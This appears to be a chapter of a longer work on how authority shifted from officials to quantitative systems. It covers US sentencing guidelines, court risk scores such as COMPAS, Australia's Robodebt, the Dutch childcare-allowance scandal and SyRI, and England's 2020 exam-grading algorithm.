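The sentencing guidelines stopped being binding because of the right to a jury. A jury had convicted Freddie Booker on evidence of 92.5 grams of crack cocaine, which carried a guideline maximum of just under 22 years. At sentencing, the judge decided that Booker had probably dealt in another 566 grams. That raised the range to between 30 years and life, and the judge gave him 30 years. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that judges could not raise a binding range by finding such facts themselves. As a remedy, it made the guidelines advisory.

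Judges still have to calculate the range first and explain any sentence outside it. In *Rita v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court let appeals courts presume that a sentence inside the range is reasonable, though they may not presume that one outside it is unreasonable. In *Gall v. United States*, later that year, the Court told them to defer to the trial judge whether the sentence is inside the range or outside it. But a judge who departs far from the range needs a stronger justification, so the rules still favor sentences inside it, though less than they used to.

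Judges used their new freedom gradually. In the Fourth Circuit, which runs from Maryland to South Carolina, 66.2 per cent of sentences in the first months after *Booker* fell within the guideline range, according to *Sentences Relative to the Guideline Range by Circuit and District*. By fiscal year 2025, the share had fallen to 46.7 per cent. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Fraud Offenses* finds that average fraud sentences nearly matched the bottom of the range until 2005, then rose more slowly than the range did.

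The national figures for 2025, from the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range*, cover 66,036 cases.

| Sentence | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Within the range | 51.5% |
| Below it, at the prosecution's request or with its agreement | 25.2% |
| Below it, without the prosecution's support | 18.6% |
| Above it | 4.8% |

Prosecutors thus backed more than half of the sentences below the range, and judges went below it without their backing in fewer than one case in five. In the other half of the table, judges who sentenced within the range may have agreed with it rather than merely obeyed it.

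The share of sentences within the range had fallen to 41.9 per cent in 2022 but reached 51.5 per cent in 2025, partly because the courts now sentence more people for immigration offences. For those offences, 69.8 per cent of sentences fall within the range. Outside immigration the share was about 40 per cent in 2025, and for drug trafficking only 29 per cent. Immigration cases rose from 29.7 per cent of the total in 2024, by the preliminary count in *Sentencing Commission Releases Preliminary FY24 Fourth Quarterly Data Report* (2024), to nearly 38 per cent in 2025. With the 2024 mix of cases, the share of sentences within the range would have been about 49 per cent in 2025. The change in mix therefore explains less than half of the rise from 45.7 per cent in 2024, and prosecutors or judges must also have changed what they did.

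How often judges follow the guidelines also varies widely by district. In 2025 judges in the Western District of Texas stayed within the guideline range in 76.4 per cent of cases, and those in the Northern District of California did so in 11.8 per cent. The Texas court hears many more immigration cases, but caseload alone probably doesn't explain so wide a gap. The reformers of 1984 had set out to remove unequal treatment.

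The sentencing table has hardly changed. *Booker v. United States and Its Place in the History* criticizes the manual for still looking much as it did in January 2005. The procedure for using the table has become simpler. Judges used to calculate the range, consider the manual's own grounds for departing from it, and then weigh the general aims of sentencing set by Congress, according to the National Law Review. Because judges were increasingly skipping the second step, the Commission abolished it from 1 November 2025, a change described in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Quarterly Data Report* (2026). Judges can also consult the Commission's online tool, which shows the average and median sentences of similar defendants. The tool receives nearly 5,000 visits a month, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2025).

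### Bail in Kentucky

The sentencing guidelines were binding on judges at first and later became advisory. Most risk scores in American courts have always been advisory, so they allow a fairer test of how a number affects judges who still make the final decision.

Kentucky passed a law in 2011 that required judges to consider a risk score when they set bail, the conditions on which a defendant can go home before trial. Judges were supposed to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, unless they gave a reason. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied the effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using records of more than a million criminal cases from before and after the law. If judges had followed the recommendations, about 90 per cent of defendants would have gone home at once without paying, but judges allowed this for 29 per cent. The number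 of people released before trial rose only a little, and missed court dates and new offences also rose. Within a few years judges had largely gone back to setting bail as they had before the law.

Judges also differed from one another as much as ever. *Justice on a Budget* reports that in 2018 judges in Boyd County, Kentucky, released 17 per cent of defendants without financial conditions, against 65 per cent in neighbouring Lawrence County. Something similar happened in Harris County, Texas, where a federal court found that judges had departed from recommendations to release people as much as 66 per cent of the time, according to *Judging Risk*.

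The Kentucky law required judges to give reasons for departing from the risk score, which should have shifted authority to the score. But a few words were enough to meet the requirement, and nobody did much with them. A duty to explain constrains people only if someone reads the explanation and can act on it, as appeal courts could under the federal sentencing guidelines.

### Sentencing in Virginia

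Virginia provides the most careful evidence on sentencing. In 1994 the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, it aimed to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders from prison or jail. Its sentencing commission used the records of 1,500 offenders to build a score predicting who would be convicted of another felony within three years. From July 2002 a prosecutor or probation officer calculated the score on a worksheet for eligible people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences. If the score was low enough, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommended an alternative punishment.

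In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) first compared people just on either side of the cut-off for a diversion recommendation, as economists had done with mortgages at a credit score of 620. Those recommended for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter, so judges did pay attention to the recommendation. But they diverted fewer than half of the people recommended.

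Stevenson and Doleac measured how sentences changed after 2002 for eligible defendants and subtracted the change for ineligible defendants. Overall imprisonment of nonviolent offenders stayed the same, but judges became more lenient towards people with low scores and harsher towards those with high scores. There was no robust sign that crime fell, as it should have if the score had helped judges imprison the people most likely to reoffend. Judges also appeared to use the score less over time.

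These results are disappointing compared with the forecasts. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that using an algorithm to decide pretrial detention could cut crime by up to 24 per cent without increasing the jail population. Their estimate came from a simulation in which the algorithm made the decisions, and it assumed that judges were trying to predict crime and doing it badly.

Virginia's judges often had aims other than predicting reoffending. Young people reoffend more, so the score counted youth against them, whereas courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the score raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, and their sentences by 12 per cent. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 points and 53 per cent. The judges penalised youth less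 than the score did, and it is hard to call that an error. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) add that following every recommendation would also have put fewer people behind bars, so the judges' departures from the score favoured the young but left more people imprisoned overall.

The score also predicted reoffending poorly. Even under ideal conditions, such models explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in who reoffended, although they could still rank many defendants usefully. Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide effect on racial disparities in sentencing. But in the courts that relied on the score most, sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for white defendants, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient with white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same high score.

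The form helps to explain why the score had so little influence on judges. A Virginia judge who sentences outside the recommended range must give written reasons, and judges stay inside it about 80 per cent of the time. But the ticked box widened the range of acceptable sentences, so a judge could follow or ignore the risk-based recommendation without explanation. Judges who usually followed the sentencing table felt free to disregard the risk score printed just below it.

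For sex offenders the state wanted the opposite result. High scores raised the top of the range by 50, 100 or 300 per cent, and nothing in the scheme lowered anyone's range. People just above a cut-off got sentences 34 per cent longer than people just below it, yet sentences became shorter across all those convicted of rape. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient. Judges told them in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends is far worse for a judge than locking up someone who would not have. In Virginia the legislature decides every eight years whether to keep a judge. The evidence for this suspicion is thin, but if it is right, officials who fear blame may use a number to justify leniency as well as severity.

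### The secret score in Wisconsin

Virginia's worksheet was public, so a defendant could check the sum, but Eric Loomis could not check the risk score used at his sentencing in Wisconsin. Prosecutors had linked him to a 2013 drive-by shooting. He denied involvement and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His pre-sentence report included a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned the rating when he refused probation and sent Loomis to prison for six years. The company treated its formula as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could see how it weighed his answers.

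Loomis argued that the use of a risk score in his sentencing denied him due process, because he could not challenge the score's accuracy and because he was being judged by what groups of other people had done. Wisconsin's Supreme Court rejected his appeal in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the facts that went into the score, many of which came from his own answers and public records. It also thought the judge would have given the same sentence without the score.

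The court barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Each report with a COMPAS score must carry written warnings that the formula is secret, that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population, that some studies had questioned its treatment of minorities, and that its makers designed it for decisions about treatment and supervision, not sentencing.

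On paper, this reverses the usual burden, because a judge who agrees with the score has to justify the sentence without it. In practice the limits are weak. In any criminal case a judge can cite other reasons for a sentence, such as the defendant's record, and nobody can tell how far the score influenced the judge's view of them. A judge who reads the warnings knows to be careful but not how far to discount the score. The court could probably have insisted on an open formula without losing much accuracy. Stevenson and Doleac cite research in which simple tools using two facts about a person predicted as well as COMPAS, which has access to 136.

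The warning about minorities referred to a dispute from two months earlier. The news organisation ProPublica had found that among Florida defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS labelled Black people as higher risk almost twice as often as white people. The company replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Both statements can be true. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 60 per cent of those labelled high risk reoffend, as do 20 per cent of those labelled low risk. If the program labels 500 people in the first group as high risk, 600 people in that group never reoffend, and 200 of them, or 33 per cent, are labelled high risk. If it labels 200 people in the second group as high risk, 720 never reoffend, and 80 of them, or 11 per cent, are labelled high risk. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally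 cannot equalise both the chance of reoffending at a given score and the share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk, so a court has to decide which kind of fairness it wants.

### Who overrides the score

By 2019 courts in 28 states used risk scores at sentencing, and so did some counties in at least seven more. The uses vary, and Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) lists both a Colorado provision that applies only to sex offenders and general sentencing rules in Alabama. Congress gave a score more direct force in the First Step Act of 2018. Federal prisoners can earn credits towards earlier release from prison by taking part in programmes, but they generally need a warden's approval to use the credits unless the official tool rates them as a minimum or low risk.

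In November 2020, California voters rejected a law that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessments. The bail industry had campaigned against the law to protect its business, and some civil rights groups opposed it because they distrusted the scores.

People in the courts have mostly adapted the scores to their own purposes. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, observed the pretrial officers who prepare the assessments and found that personal, professional and organisational pressures led them to override the recommendations. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large criminal courts and found that they used the scores strategically to manage competing demands. A score can lend legitimacy to a decision that someone will dislike, but its errors can also make the decision harder to defend.

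Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that detains migrants, has its own risk tool, and *Risk Assessment as Policy* finds that its officers almost never released a person whom the tool recommended detaining. Judges in Virginia, by contrast, overrode 57 per cent of recommendations to divert offenders and 27 per cent of recommendations against diversion, by the article's count. The article suggests that immigration officers may lack the independence to disagree with the tool. That seems likely, since an officer who releases the wrong person has to answer to a superior, who can also change what the tool recommends.

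## Three automated government systems that were withdrawn

The risk scores in American courts usually went to a judge who could ignore them. People in Australia, the Netherlands and England had less protection from the numbers their governments' systems produced. Australian officials rarely checked the numbers, Dutch officials could not see the reasons for them, and English teachers could not change them. All three governments eventually withdrew their systems. England's withdrew its system four days after publishing the results, while Australia's kept its system for three years after the letters began to arrive in bulk.

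### An averaged income

Australia pays unemployment benefit by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. Recipients report their earnings to Centrelink, the benefits agency. Employers separately tell the tax office what they paid each worker, often as a single total for the year. For years, officials had compared the two records to find people who might have been overpaid. From 2015 they used the yearly total to calculate the debt itself, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt.

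Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year and then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights she correctly reports no income and draws the full benefit. Robodebt spread the total pay an employer reported evenly over the period the employer gave. If her employer gave the whole year as the period, the system divided her A$13,000 by 26 and assigned her A$500 in each fortnight.

In 2016 an unemployed person could earn $104 a fortnight without losing any benefit. The benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned between $104 and $254, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. Someone who earned $500 in a fortnight therefore lost $222.60 of the benefit.

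| | Her real income | Averaged income | Supposed overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work, no benefit | $1,000 each | $500 each | none |
| 13 fortnights out of work, full benefit | $0 each | $500 each | $222.60 each |
| Whole year | $13,000 | $13,000 | $2,893.80 |

The department added a 10 per cent penalty, which brought her bill to $3,183.18. Averaging also understated her income while she was working, but she was drawing no benefit then, so that mistake did not reduce the debt.

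### Reversing the burden of proof

A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, later investigated Robodebt. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), compares the scheme with the older method. Compliance officers used to review about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the figures still disagreed, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. The department might claim a debt only after these checks.

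Under Robodebt, the recipient got a letter and had to explain the discrepancy online. If she did not reply or could not supply acceptable details, the system averaged her income and raised the debt. The same could happen if she correctly confirmed that she had earned $13,000 that year. Nobody warned her how the department would use her answer.

A creditor normally has to prove that a debt exists. Robodebt reversed this burden of proof, so recipients had to show that they owed nothing, using payslips up to five years old. The department's own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had since closed, and some recipients did not want a former boss to learn that they had been on benefits. In *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, Community Legal Centres Australia objects that the department demanded these payslips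 although it had the power to obtain the records itself.

Members of the public had to justify any departure from the department's figure, as a loan officer does when a bank relies on a number, but the debt notices did not explain how the department had reached it. Compliance officers might have helped, but managers told them to send callers back to the website, and the designers had deliberately left the compliance section's telephone number off the letters. In trials in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people had made contact, so officials could expect most debts to be based on averaging. By late January 2017, 76 per cent of the people who had been through the online system, or 99,404, had debts based on averaging.

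Saving labour explains this scheme better than Porter's thesis does. No outsider had accused the compliance officers of favouritism. Ministers wanted to cut spending, and the department proposed to examine 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, far more than its staff could review by hand.

### Five years of warnings

The first objections came in late 2014 from lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law. They pointed out that the law required actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 their minister, Scott Morrison, who later became prime minister, signed a document recording the department's advice that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary.

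The department began sending 20,000 letters a week in September 2016. By December the press was reporting many cases of people whose debts were demonstrably wrong, some of whom had first heard about the debt from a debt collector. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister that month and explained what was wrong with averaging. Ministers answered that the method had not changed and that they were recovering taxpayers' money. The Commission found that one minister, Alan Tudge, abused his power by using information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

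The government's most useful defence came from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about departments. The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 criticised the scheme for shifting "complex fact finding" to individuals, according to The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017). But Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017) quotes the report's finding that the system was "capable of accurately calculating the debt". That could be true for someone who entered correct pay for every fortnight, but most people had not done so. Ministers and officials cited the report in response to critics. The Commission found that officials had given the Ombudsman a false explanation of the 2014 legal advice.

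Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and several of its members ruled that income averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department followed each ruling in the individual case and did not appeal, but it kept using averaging for other recipients. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this first level, so other recipients could not easily learn of them. In August 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that the method was not permissible, but the draft never became a final opinion and nobody acted on it.

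### The test cases and the repayments

Two clients of Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. The department recalculated Madeleine Masterton's debt as zero and so avoided a ruling. During Deanna Amato's case, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, concluded that averaged data could not establish a debt without other evidence. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone. It settled Amato's case with a court declaration that averaged data alone could not establish a debt.

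In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. In May 2020, after the Solicitor-General advised that it was bound to lose a class action over the debts, the government had agreed to refund the money and cancel what was still owed. It paid another $112 million to settle the class action. The judge called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration", but saw little evidence that officials had known it was unlawful.

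The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two claimants used them to seek a new settlement, alleging misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. In June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia approved up to $548.5 million more, including $475 million in compensation (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026). About 125,000 people had registered, according to SBS, so the average payment would be roughly $3,500 after deducting the litigation funder's $35 million.

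Most people from whom the department collected money can receive $1,750 without further evidence. Those who never paid can receive $1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Anyone in either group can instead ask for an individual assessment, with up to $50,000 for psychiatric illness. Some bereaved people can also claim if a Robodebt contributed to the death and the loss made them ill. People who answered the original letter with their own income details, and so never had an averaged debt, get nothing. One objector complained that victims now had to produce evidence from a period when many could not afford a doctor. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia says it expects the fixed payments to go out between October 2026 and March 2027, and individual ones to start in mid-2028.

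According to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*, the scheme was meant to save $4.7 billion but saved only $406 million and cost $971 million.

### The Dutch risk score

The Dutch tax authority pays working parents a childcare allowance in advance, based on their own estimates, and settles the account later. In 2013 journalists revealed that a gang had claimed allowances in the names of Bulgarians who hardly lived in the Netherlands, and politicians demanded stricter controls. That year the authority introduced a risk classification model, which scored applications by how likely they were to contain errors. Officials checked those with the highest scores by hand.

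The model used machine learning to find its own warning signs. One was a low income, which had raised the score since at least March 2016, according to NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021). Another was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to a press article in Maryland General Assembly records, the score also rose for people on a secret blacklist of suspected fraudsters, some listed because of unsubstantiated tips.

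Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) explains that the official who received a high-scoring file was not told why the score was high. The reason might have been a suspicious invoice or a foreign passport, and an official who knew it was the passport could have discounted the score. The official formally made the decision but, without a reason, had no basis for rejecting the score. The safest course was probably to keep looking for a problem, and a year of childcare invoices, contracts and bank statements often contains a mistake.

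Nationality had some bearing on entitlement because some foreign parents needed a residence permit, but officials could have checked the permit. Amnesty, quoted by DutchNews.nl (2021), argues that scoring nationality revealed an assumption that people of certain nationalities were more likely to commit fraud. The tax authority also kept records of second nationalities, which it should have deleted in 2014. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that it still held them for 1.4 million people in May 2018. The Dutch data protection authority called this processing unlawful and discriminatory, and in November 2021 it fined the finance minister €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021).

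### Why small mistakes ruined families

A high score led only to an inspection, and the financial damage came from the repayment rules. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and the tax authority held that anyone who could not prove they had paid their full share was entitled to no allowance at all.

Suppose a year's childcare cost €12,000, of which the allowance covered €10,000 and the parents owed €2,000, but they could prove paying only €1,500 of their share. In proportion to the costs they could prove, they should have received €9,583 and returned €417. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they had to return the full €10,000. The authority might make the same finding for several years at once. It also classed many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and then refused them the usual affordable payment plan.

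The tax authority argued that the law left it no choice, and the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, agreed until October 2019. Parents who appealed therefore often lost, even with a good lawyer. The algorithm can thus explain only part of the affair. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021) dates the injustice from 2004, nine years before the model existed. An unbiased model would have spread the inspections more fairly, but it would still have sent officials to look for small errors that carried ruinous penalties under the law.

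People who dealt with many families were the first to notice a pattern. A childminding agency in Eindhoven found that a tax official kept records of parents with dual nationality. A daycare centre in Almere realised that half its parents had lost their allowance and that almost all of those parents had foreign backgrounds. Both went to the data protection authority, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office accused of racial profiling in daycare fraud investigations* (2019). The lawyer Eva González Pérez had been representing parents from the Eindhoven agency since 2014. In 2017 the national ombudsman recommended compensation for about 230 families in that group, but the tax authority did not pay it. Two members of parliament and reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL kept asking questions.

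In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the cabinet resigned the following month. By the end of 2025 officials had assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications for redress, according to a Dutch government letter. Every parent they recognise as a victim receives at least €30,000, however small the original debt. The average is about €40,400 and the total had passed €1.7 billion, according to answers published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). The flat minimum spared parents from proving their losses with documents they often no longer had, but it also overpaid some of them. In July 2026 the state secretary for finance was still answering parliament's questions about possible over-compensation (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026).

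### The SyRI judgment

Opponents of another Dutch system won in court without having to show that it had wrongly accused anyone. SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, combined records from different public bodies and flagged people to investigate for benefit, allowance or tax fraud. Agencies used it in what officials considered problem neighbourhoods. Seven parties, including a committee of human rights lawyers, brought the challenge, according to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor de Mensenrechten et al. v. The Netherlands*. Philip Alston, the United Nations rapporteur on extreme poverty, warned the judges in a brief quoted by ASIL that SyRI threatened the rights of the poorest in particular.

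On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court held that the law authorising SyRI violated the right to private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*), and the government did not appeal. The court accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud. But the state had refused to disclose the risk model, so the court could not check whether the model discriminated, and people could not defend themselves against a score they might never hear about. Nazir's *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR* emphasises the risk of stigmatising whole neighbourhoods.

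In the Loomis case, Wisconsin's judges had asked mainly whether the secret score changed one man's sentence. The Dutch judges asked whether the state could justify the system at all, which put the burden of proof on the state. The childcare parents did not have that advantage, because their appeals were about whether each of them had followed the rules.

### Grades from a school's past

England cancelled its school exams on 18 March 2020 because of the coronavirus. In *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), the exams regulator Ofqual said the aim was to give pupils the grade they would most likely have achieved. Ofqual asked teachers to propose a grade for each pupil and to rank everyone taking the same subject at the school. It had reason to doubt the proposed grades, because a strict teacher would have put her own pupils at a disadvantage.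 The proposed grades averaged about half a grade above those of earlier years, according to TeachingTimes' *An Evaluation of Centre Assessment Grades From Summer 2020*.

This fits Porter's account of mechanical objectivity well. Universities needed to compare pupils from thousands of schools and could not know which teachers to trust, so the regulator used a rule. For A-levels, the exams that decide university entry, the share of a school's pupils who could receive each grade in a subject was roughly

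share = C + r × (q − p)

Here *C* is the share of pupils at the school who got that grade in recent years, usually the last three. The share of this year's pupils predicted to get it is *q*, and the share predicted for the earlier pupils is *p*. Statisticians made both predictions from pupils' results in GCSEs, the exams taken at 16, using the national link between GCSE and A-level results. The fraction of this year's pupils with GCSE records is *r*.

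Suppose a school has 20 chemistry pupils, all with GCSE records, and 10 per cent of its past pupils got an A*, the top grade. If GCSE results predict A*s for 17 per cent of this year's group and predicted them for 12 per cent of the earlier ones, the formula gives 10 + (17 − 12) = 15 per cent. The three pupils whom the teachers ranked highest therefore get an A*, and the fourth doesn't, however good she is. If a school has had no A* in three years and this year's intake is similar, the past share, *C*, is zero and the two predictions, *q* and *p*, are equal, so even an outstanding pupil can't get one. The formula also applied to the lowest grades, so a school where pupils regularly failed could expect another fail even if its teachers thought everyone would pass.

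Teachers' proposed grades had no effect in groups of more than 15 pupils. Pupils in groups of five or fewer received the proposed grades, and those in mid-sized groups received a mixture of proposed and calculated grades. Ofqual then made final adjustments to keep national results steady. Private schools have more small classes, and their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2 points at comprehensive schools. A head teacher could not override a result. A school could appeal if someone had used the wrong data, but not because the formula had given a pupil an inaccurate grade.

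Critics had warned in advance that the method would "significantly penalise fast-improving schools", according to correspondence reported by John Dickens in *Schools Week* (2021). The Royal Statistical Society had offered two experts in April, but objected to the confidentiality agreement Ofqual wanted them to sign.

### Four days in August

Pupils received their A-level grades on 13 August. About 280,000 grades, or 39.1 per cent, were lower than teachers had proposed, including some 25,000 that were at least two grades lower. Only about 2 per cent were higher.

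The government's position was already weak. Scotland had abandoned a similar method on 11 August, a week after publishing its results, and that night English ministers promised that pupils could appeal using their practice exam results. Ofqual published rules for these appeals on Saturday 15 August and withdrew them within hours. Pupils protested in London, and members of the governing party joined the critics. On Monday 17 August the government and Ofqual gave way and let pupils receive their teacher's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records.

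Ministers resisted using teachers' grades for those four days because doing so would raise results sharply, and universities were already filling places. But GCSE results for a much larger group were due on 20 August, and ministers would have faced the same protests again. With teachers' grades, the share of A and A* grades rose from about 25 per cent in 2019 to about 38 per cent. Two-thirds of A-level students had at least one grade raised. Some had meanwhile lost a university place, and although the government lifted its limit on student numbers, not every course had room that autumn.

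Private schools gained from the formula's rule on small classes, which partly supported the most common accusation, that the formula favoured the rich. But Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) found that the cuts to teachers' grades were of similar size across social groups. The cuts were larger for better-off pupils among A and A* grades, and for poorer pupils among lower grades.

### Why the speed differed

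| | Robodebt | Childcare allowance | A-level grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Bulk letters from September 2016 | Injustice from 2004, model from 2013 | 13 August 2020 |
| End | November 2019 | Repayment rule, October 2019 | 17 August 2020 |
| Scale | 433,000 people over four years | More than 69,000 applicants for redress | 280,000 grades cut in one day |
| What people could compare | Their payslips, if they still had them | Little, because they did not know the reason | Their teacher's grade |

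The difference seems to have depended less on publicity than on how people learned they were affected. Australian newspapers exposed Robodebt within about three months of the first bulk letters, but the scheme continued for almost three more years. Australians opened their letters alone, in different weeks, and many never received one because they had moved. English pupils all learned their results on one morning, among friends and teachers who were just as surprised. In the Netherlands, it took a daycare centre with dozens of affected families to notice that the cases were connected.

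Robodebt's error was the easiest of the three to prove, but it was not the quickest to be corrected. Proving it took only a few payslips and a calculator. No pupil could prove that a calculated grade was wrong, because the exam had never taken place and many of the teachers' grades were too high. But pupils also had a grade from a teacher who knew them, and that comparison was enough to persuade the public.

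Social standing probably made a large difference. Morrison had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", although the Commission heard that fraud in the welfare system was tiny. Dutch officials likewise treated parents as suspects. People who complain about a debt are easy to dismiss once ministers have described them as cheats, but no minister could describe a whole year of school-leavers and their teachers that way. Many of the pupils' parents had also voted for the government.

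However, conceding was also much easier in England. The teachers' grades were ready to use and cost the Treasury little, whereas Australian ministers would have had to give up promised savings and admit that hundreds of thousands of debts were unlawful. The ministers gave in when their own lawyers told them they would lose, which suggests that the consequences of continuing mattered as well as sympathy for the victims. There are only three cases, and the poorer group was also the more expensive one to repay, so nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

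Legal help was decisive in Australia, where the scheme was illegal from the start and protest had failed. The Conversation fairly credits legal aid along with activists, journalists and politicians, but those three groups had been at work since 2016, and the scheme ended within a year of Masterton's claim. Legal help was not enough for the Dutch parents while the highest court agreed with the tax authority. It was not needed in England, where 18-year-old Curtis Parfitt-Ford threatened to sue but the government gave way before any hearing.

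The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government take account of this work when it funds legal aid, that independent experts be able to examine the rules behind automated decisions, and that the tribunal publish its important first-level rulings. Publication might have shortened the affair considerably. A recipient who won in 2017 cleared only her own debt, but others could have used the ruling to challenge theirs if they had been able to read it.

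## The cases compared: what moved authority and what resisted

Robodebt recipients could clear a debt only by proving the department wrong, while British actuaries never had to follow anyone else's table. The table below compares these cases with the others. The opacity column uses Burrell's three kinds: secret, technical and machine-learned. The last column gives the time to the result from the start of either the dispute or general use, so its figures are only roughly comparable.

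| Case | Who demanded justification | Who lost discretion | Opacity | Who could override | Who resisted | Result | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British life offices | Parliament | Nobody | Technical | Actuaries | Actuaries | Disclosure, no compulsory table | 17 (1853–1870) |
| American life insurance | State legislatures | Medical directors | Technical | Medical directors, by disputing an entry | Black politicians and lawyers | No race prices for new customers | About 80 (1884 to early 1960s) |
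| Dams | Congress and rival agencies | Army engineers | Technical, partly secret | Congress | The Yavapai and other residents | Orme Dam dropped, ratio kept | 13 (1968–1981) |
| Regulation | White House | Agency officials | Technical | The president | Critics of pricing lives, later the EPA's leaders | Test kept, but the EPA stopped pricing cleaner air | 45 (1981–2026) |
| Credit scoring | Congress, then loan buyers | Loan officers | Secret, sometimes machine-learned | Loan officers, with reasons | Civil rights groups | Race and sex barred from formulas | 2 (1974–1976) |
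| Federal sentencing table | Congress | Judges | Technical | Judges, subject to appeal | Judges and defendants | Table became advisory | 18 (1987–2005) |
| Court risk scores | State legislatures | Few judges | Some secret | Judges | Judges | Little lasting effect | A few |
| Robodebt | Nobody outside government | Compliance officers | Secret | Recipients with payslips | Recipients and legal aid | Ended, money repaid | 3 (2016–2019) |
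| Dutch childcare allowance | Politicians, after a fraud | Tax officials | Secret and machine-learned | Tax officials | Parents, lawyers, MPs, journalists | Repayment rule ended, compensation | 15 (2004–2019) |
| English exam grades | Universities, indirectly | Teachers | Technical | Nobody | Pupils and parents | Ended, grades replaced | 4 days |

### The steps of transfer

Authority usually moved in small steps, and the clearest example comes from Dutch student grants. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes an office whose officials once knew most of the students and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were doing. Officials could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car might decide that the student could pay for himself.

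From the mid-1960s, computers stored the office's records and printed its letters. Standard letters required standard categories of decision, which required standard facts, so automating each step forced the office to formalise the one before. By the early 1980s, officials could do little except accept or reject the computer's proposed decision, and in practice they pressed a button to accept it. A 1986 law spelled out the assessment in detail, and clerks who typed in forms replaced the officials. A person then assessed a case only if the student objected. From about 1996, the office began connecting its system to other agencies' data, including the tax authority's income records.

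The historical cases all had a standard record, such as a credit file, an offence level or a year's pay. But a standard record moves little authority by itself. British actuaries worked from standard tables for decades and still chose their own assumptions.

A threshold turns the record into a decision. The threshold was a benefit-cost ratio of 1 for dams and a credit score of 620 for many mortgages. British life offices never had a threshold. A threshold can also be set before there is a standard way to calculate the number it applies to. Congress set the one for dams in 1936, fourteen years before the agencies proposed a common method.

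Authority passes to a quantitative system when people have to explain departures from its results. Federal judges had to defend sentences outside the guideline range to an appeals court, and banks had to justify to regulators any exceptions their loan officers made. Virginia's risk score came with no such duty, and Kentucky's had one that carried no force in practice. Robodebt placed the duty on welfare recipients, and England's exam regulator allowed schools no departures.

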